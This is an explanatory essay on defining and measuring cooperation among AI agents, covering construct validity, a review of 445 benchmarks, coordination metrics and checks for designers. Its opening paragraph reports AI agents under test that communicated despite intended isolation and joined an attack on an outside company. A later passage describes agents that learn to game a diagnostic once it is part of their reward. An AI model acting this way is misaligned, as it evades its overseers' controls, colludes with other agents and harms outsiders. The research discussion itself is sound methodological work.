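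In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing worked together in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report for the research organization METR, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated although OpenAI meant to keep them isolated, and that about 700 joined the attack. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. These figures are approximate because the investigators had incomplete records and analysed them with AI tools that were often unreliable. Sharing information and apparently making sacrifices for the group would count as cooperation under several definitions researchers use, even though nobody had authorised the agents' common goal and the attack harmed an outside company.

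A definition of cooperation therefore has to say whose gains and losses count. Dafoe and colleagues define it as improving joint welfare, which is unclear until someone chooses which agents to include. If only the two shops are included, raising prices improves joint welfare by 16. If buyers are included too, raising prices lowers the total by 18 and leaves some people worse off, so it isn't cooperation whether "joint" refers to the total or to everyone's interests. But if a researcher gives a buyer's loss less than 16 ÷ 34, or about 47 percent, of the weight of an equal gain to a shop, raising prices increases the weighted total.

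A definition of cooperation that rules out any loss to outsiders would be too strict. A winning StarCraft team destroys its opponents, and two shops that share a van may take customers from a third by lowering their prices. Most people would still call both cooperation. The definition has to specify which losses count against the group. For instance, it might count higher prices for customers but not a rival's defeat in a fair contest. People will disagree about which losses should count, but readers can only dispute the researcher's choice if the researcher has written it down.

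The definition must also specify who authorised the joint goal, separately from who benefits. Managers who meet to fix prices have authorised their goal, but their customers still lose. Parcel robots that decided to carry the neighbours' parcels for free would benefit outsiders while using their owner's batteries without permission. It also matters whose authority the goal rests on, because two shop owners can approve a shared van but can't consent to higher prices on their customers' behalf.

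There is a reasonable case for using "cooperation" neutrally, so that cartels count as cooperating. Game theorists already use the word this way, and it highlights that memory, patience and punishment can sustain both collusion and the protection of a shared resource. Training that makes agents better at one might make them better at the other. The neutral sense is safe as long as readers don't take the word as praise, which is the moral overreading that Nandi and Eliott warn about. A researcher who uses it for the two shops could report that profit rose by 0.8, that buyers lost 34, and that the owners had asked for profit but never for a joint price.

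## How to test whether a score still measures the concept

After defining "cooperation", including whose losses count, a designer still has to show that a particular score fits the definition. Psychologists have long had the same problem with traits such as personality, which nobody can observe directly. They use the term "construct validity" for how well a score fits its concept, and AI researchers have begun to adopt their tests for it.

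Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) stress in *Measurement to Meaning* that validity is a property of the claims people base on a score, so the same score can support one claim and not another. A count of 60 parcels an hour is direct evidence that two robots deliver 60 parcels an hour in this building. It is weaker evidence that they would do so in another building, and much weaker evidence that they cooperate. The parcel rate is a *criterion*, which a researcher can measure directly, while cooperation is a *construct*, an abstract concept measurable only through a definition and indirect signs.

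### Four kinds of evidence

Suppose the designer of the parcel robots defines cooperation as helping a robot that has fallen behind whenever this saves the team time. Her score is the share of delays in which the other robot took over some of the late robot's parcels.

A score has *content validity* if it covers everything in the concept's definition and nothing else. To test this, she could ask people outside the project to list ways of helping a late robot, then check which of them change the score. Clearing the doorway would not change it, so the score leaves out part of the concept. Taking over a parcel would raise the score even when this slows the team down, so the score also counts something outside the definition.

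*Convergent validity* means that the score agrees with other measures of the same concept. Observers could watch recordings of many teams and rate how helpful the robots are. The designer could then check whether the teams with high ratings also have high scores. The two measures have to be independent. Reward and constructive interdependence agreed closely in Forced Coordination, but probably only because both were based on counting soups.

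A score has *discriminant validity* if it doesn't change with things that should be separate from the concept. If the designer fitted the same robots with faster motors, parcels per hour would rise even though the robots were no more helpful. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) describes a similar separation between capability and cooperation in language models, and warns that a regulator who certified agents by their capability scores would not learn whether they cooperate. It acknowledges that nobody has tested whether the pattern holds when the games are framed differently.

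A score has *predictive validity* if it predicts a later outcome that matters. The designer could score several teams in simulation, then slow one robot in each team in the real warehouse and see whether the high-scoring teams lose fewer deliveries. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026) uses economic games to predict how well teams of language models do scientific work. A successful prediction is useful, but it doesn't show that cooperation explains the result. Models that reason well might do better at both the games and the science, so a researcher also needs discriminant evidence.

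### A review of 445 benchmarks

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, examined how often researchers provide evidence of this kind. Their 29 expert reviewers studied 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Of these benchmarks, 78.2 percent defined what they were meant to measure, and the reviewers judged 47.8 percent of those definitions to be contested. Among benchmarks with and without a definition, they marked 225 targets as contested and 203 as widely agreed.

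The share with definitions is higher than one might expect, given that Wallach and colleagues think researchers often skip this step. Both groups could be right, because Bean and colleagues seem to have accepted looser definitions. They praise the definition in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, because its creators described the problems and called them useful for probing "informal reasoning". Wallach and colleagues would probably want informal reasoning to be defined too.

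Only 53.4 percent of the benchmark papers presented evidence of construct validity, and 16 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These percentages are approximate because when two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.524, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The review also left out benchmarks that companies released without peer review.

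Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations, each with a checklist. The table applies them to an invented cooperation benchmark.

| Recommendation | What a designer could do |
|---|---|
| Define the phenomenon | Choose one sense of "cooperation" and list what it excludes |
| Measure only the phenomenon | Check first that agents can do the arithmetic or steering the game requires |
| Build a representative set of tasks | Include layouts that one agent could complete alone |
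| Acknowledge the limits of reused data | Report which weaknesses a new version of an old game keeps |
| Prepare for contamination | Keep some games unpublished, since models may have read about the famous ones |
| Use statistics to compare models | Repeat runs and report the uncertainty |
| Analyse errors | Separate agents that ignored a request for help from those that never noticed it |
| Justify construct validity | Explain why this score should count as cooperation, and compare it with existing ones |

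### Three accounts of validity

Researchers disagree about how much evidence they need to claim that a score measures a construct. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, compares three accounts of construct validity from psychology, using reasoning in language models as the main example.

Denny Borsboom's *causal account* is the most demanding. It requires that the construct exist in whoever takes the test and that differences in it cause the differences in scores. If cooperation means what Norman meant, the robots would need a joint intention that causes them to help. Freiesleben considers such claims hard to defend for language models. Researchers have found internal mechanisms for narrow things such as adding numbers or representing the Golden Gate Bridge, but the evidence for anything as broad as reasoning is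 fragmentary.

In their *inferential account*, Samuel Messick and Michael Kane ask whether evidence supports the conclusions people draw from a score and the uses they make of it. A warehouse manager could apply this account without deciding whether robots have intentions. Freiesleben objects that it helps little in working out what the construct is, which is the main difficulty with a contested word.

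Freiesleben favours the *nomological account*, which Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed in 1955. A nomological network maps how a concept should relate to other concepts and to things people can observe. The parcel robots' designer might expect helping to be more common in robots that predict their partner's route well, and to be unrelated to motor speed. She would check whether the scores fit these expectations. A designer who defines cooperation as sacrifice would also expect helping to continue when it reduces the helper's reward. This is a different network and therefore a different concept, even though both designers call it cooperation.

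Borsboom objects that "correlations are not enough, no matter what their size". Freiesleben replies that if a real cause exists, it should produce systematic correlations, so a fit with the network is at least necessary. This is a reasonable defence of checking correlations, but they still can't prove that the cause exists.

A network is also harder to build for cooperation than for reasoning. Freiesleben can start from an established theory of human cognitive abilities, and advises researchers to doubt the benchmark first when scores conflict with the theory. The literature on cooperating agents has no theory as well established, so a conflict there could just as easily come from a poor definition of cooperation as from a poor benchmark.

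Salaudeen and colleagues are more willing to do without a settled concept. Following the psychometricians Robert Lissitz and Karen Samuelsen, they allow that a test can be valid for a practical use if it reliably predicts the outcome, even when nobody agrees what it measures. But they too consider a network essential for claims about a construct, so the practical difference is small. A manager who only wants to know which robots will keep delivering after a breakdown needs a good predictor, but would have to explain what "cooperative" means to advertise the robots that way.

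### Measuring how a team coordinates

Return and win rate are still the usual measures for teams with a shared reward. Cardei, Landers and Doryab (2026), in *Coordination Matters*, propose adding measures of how the team reached its result. They group them under four dimensions:

- **Interference and redundancy**: whether agents get in each other's way or duplicate work.
- **Coordinated task completion**: whether their joint actions finish shared tasks.
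- **Participation and division of labour**: how the useful work is spread among them.
- **Coordination efficiency**: how much waiting and wasted action the work costs.

Measuring participation would show that one parcel robot was idle, which the team return did not. Cardei and colleagues measure participation in a simulated warehouse as the standard deviation of agents' deliveries divided by the mean. For two agents, deliveries of 10 and 0 give 5 ÷ 5 = 1, while deliveries of 5 and 5 give 0.

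Their most detailed tests use STAT, a simulation in which agents choose tasks, travel to them and carry them out. If several agents choose the same task at once, the nearest agent gets it and the others lose a step. The number of conflicts is the number of tasks that more than one agent chose. *Forced idle* is the number of agents that didn't get the task they chose, and *assignment diversity* is the number of different tasks the agents end up with. The table shows three invented sets of choices by five agents.

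| Tasks chosen | Conflicts | Forced idle | Assignment diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, A, B, C, D | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| A, A, B, B, C | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| A, A, A, A, A | 1 | 4 | 1 |

In the last row, all five agents head for the same task, yet the conflict count is as low as in the first row. Forced idle does differ between the two rows, so the conflict count alone would be a poor measure of coordination.

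Cardei and colleagues made 276 pairwise comparisons of learning methods across nine versions of STAT. In 121 of them, the two methods' average returns were within 1 percent of each other. Of these 121 pairs, 31 differed at least twofold in conflicts, 38 differed at least twofold in forced idle, and nine differed at least fivefold in one or both.

A twofold difference can still be small in absolute terms. Agents in STAT can't choose to wait while tasks are available, so every agent that is choosing either gets a task or is forced to idle. If five agents choose and an average of 0.1 are forced to idle in one team and 0.2 in another, forced idle is twice as high in the second team, but assignment diversity is only slightly lower, at 4.8 instead of 4.9. Consistent with this, Cardei and colleagues found that diversity varied less than the other two measures among pairs with similar returns.

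The reward also helps explain why returns were so close. An agent that loses its choice is delayed by one step and loses one point, while finishing a task early in the episode earns 30 points or more. An occasional conflict therefore barely changes the return. Whether the conflict matters depends on the application. For example, two real robots heading for the same shelf might block an aisle.

Cardei and colleagues retrained three methods with a penalty of one point for every agent that lost its choice, to find out what happens when conflicts affect the reward. The conflict rate fell by 22.4 percent for FDQN, 11.7 percent for QMIX and 3.8 percent for IQL. The return, calculated without the penalty, changed by less than 0.4 percent for all three. A researcher who looked only at returns would have concluded that the penalty had almost no effect. After retraining, IQL's conflict rate was still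 about three times FDQN's.

Low interference can also mean that agents are doing little work. On one map of the simulated warehouse, interference cancelled only 0.16 percent of movements by agents trained with MAPPO, compared with 2.27 percent for agents trained with IPPO. But the MAPPO agents made only 0.12 deliveries per episode, while the IPPO agents made 2.7. Cardei and colleagues therefore oppose replacing the return with a single coordination score, and recommend reading the measures together.

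### A procedure for designers

The cases so far suggest six checks that a designer could run on a cooperation score.

1. **State the definition and its rivals.** Write down what counts as cooperation, what doesn't, and at least one definition that a reasonable colleague might prefer. Then apply each definition to a few invented episodes, such as one robot delivering ten parcels while the other waits in the side bay. Episodes on which the definitions disagree reveal which one the score follows.

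2. **Score agents that shouldn't do well.** These include idle agents, agents that act by the clock without observing anything, and a team with one member switched off. Suppose two robots deliver 60 parcels an hour and one of them alone delivers 57. The second robot's presence then adds only 3. *How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?* (2026) argues for comparing such gains with the variation between repeated runs of the same configuration. If identical runs often differ by 4 parcels, a gain of 3 is weak evidence of teamwork. Simple agents can also expose a problem that *When Guardrails Look Effective* (2026) describes in simulated markets, where the environment partly creates behaviour that researchers then attribute to the agent.

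3. **Change the partners.** If the agents will have to work with strangers, test them with strangers. *Successful Misunderstandings* (2025) sets out a test in two phases. Agents first learn a set of signals that lets them coordinate as well as possible, perhaps while interpreting the signals differently. They then also meet new partners, which reveals whether those differences cause failures.

4. **Make cooperation optional.** In *Local Minima Drive Communications in Cooperative Interaction* (2023), two agents faced randomly placed barriers. Up to 26 percent of the layouts were unsolvable, about 30 percent were solvable without cooperation, and about 44 percent were solvable with it. A pair that never cooperated could therefore still succeed in about 30 percent of layouts. A designer should report the groups separately, and include tasks that one agent could finish alone but two could finish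 faster. Those tasks show whether agents help when nothing forces them to.

5. **Count outsiders' payoffs.** List everyone the agents affect and estimate what each gains or loses, even if the score leaves some of them out. This would have caught the two shops whose profits rose at their customers' expense. Record who authorised the joint goal as well.

6. **Recheck after training on the score.** Repeat the other checks on the newly trained agents, with at least one measure that was not part of the reward. A count of handovers, for example, may stop indicating useful help once it is part of the reward. Salaudeen and colleagues compare training towards a flawed measure with "teaching to the test".

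A score that fails a check can still be useful, but the failure limits what the designer can claim. Robots that fail with new partners may still coordinate well with the partners they trained with, and the designer can limit her claim to those partners. Passing all six checks doesn't prove that the score measures the concept, because each check covers only the agents, partners and tasks she included.

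### The Mosaic Reflection Sheet

These checks start from a written definition. Nandi and Eliott are developing the Mosaic Reflection Sheet to help designers examine the assumptions behind such a definition. They describe it as an exploratory tool for tracing what a team assumes at each stage of development. It may consist of one sheet for each of the four components of their framework. They are modelling it on a scoresheet by Winikoff and colleagues that helps people assess how explainable a system is.

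Nandi and Eliott's sheet is still a proposal. Their paper contains no finished set of questions and no test of the sheet. Their project page mentions tests of the wider framework but gives no results and doesn't refer to the sheet. The checklist by Bean and colleagues is further along, since they have published its questions and worked through them for GSM8K.

Researchers could run a fairly simple test of the sheet by taking several projects in which the reward visibly departs from the stated definition of cooperation and asking two groups of engineers to review the project documents, one with the sheet and one without. The sheet would be useful if the group that had it found more of the mismatches without raising many more false alarms. A third group, given only the instruction "write down what you mean by cooperation and compare the reward with it", would show whether the sheet adds anything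 beyond that instruction.

### What definitions and extra measures cost

Fixed definitions could narrow research. Nandi and Eliott decline to define cooperation, but they call for a standardized taxonomy of coordination, cooperation and their variants. A taxonomy would do harm if reviewers rejected papers whose ideas didn't fit it. A definition for a single study is much less restrictive, but researchers tend to look for what they have defined and may overlook an unexpected kind of teamwork. Exploratory work can reasonably start without a definition, provided the researchers don't then publish a number as a measure of cooperation.

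Agents may learn to game a diagnostic once it is part of the reward. Cardei and colleagues recommend keeping diagnostics separate from the reward, because the reward specifies what agents are trained to achieve, while diagnostics describe how they behave. Their own penalty seems to have worked without damage, but agents in STAT could not use the easiest way to cheat, which is to avoid conflicts by standing still while tasks are available. The parcel robots have no such rule, so under the same penalty robot B might learn to stay in its side bay permanently. A designer who rewards one diagnostic therefore needs another, such as participation, that is not part of the reward.

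Using several measures may also leave a designer without a clear winner. Sometimes common sense is enough, as with the warehouse agents that hardly ever got in each other's way because they delivered almost nothing. But suppose team P delivers 60 parcels an hour with 8 conflicts, and team Q delivers 58 with 2. P is better only if a conflict does less harm than losing a third of a parcel. P is probably the better choice in a wide building where robots can easily pass each other, and Q in one with narrow aisles and people walking through them. A combined score would have to fix the weight of a conflict in advance, and a buyer who saw only that score couldn't tell whether the weight suited her building.
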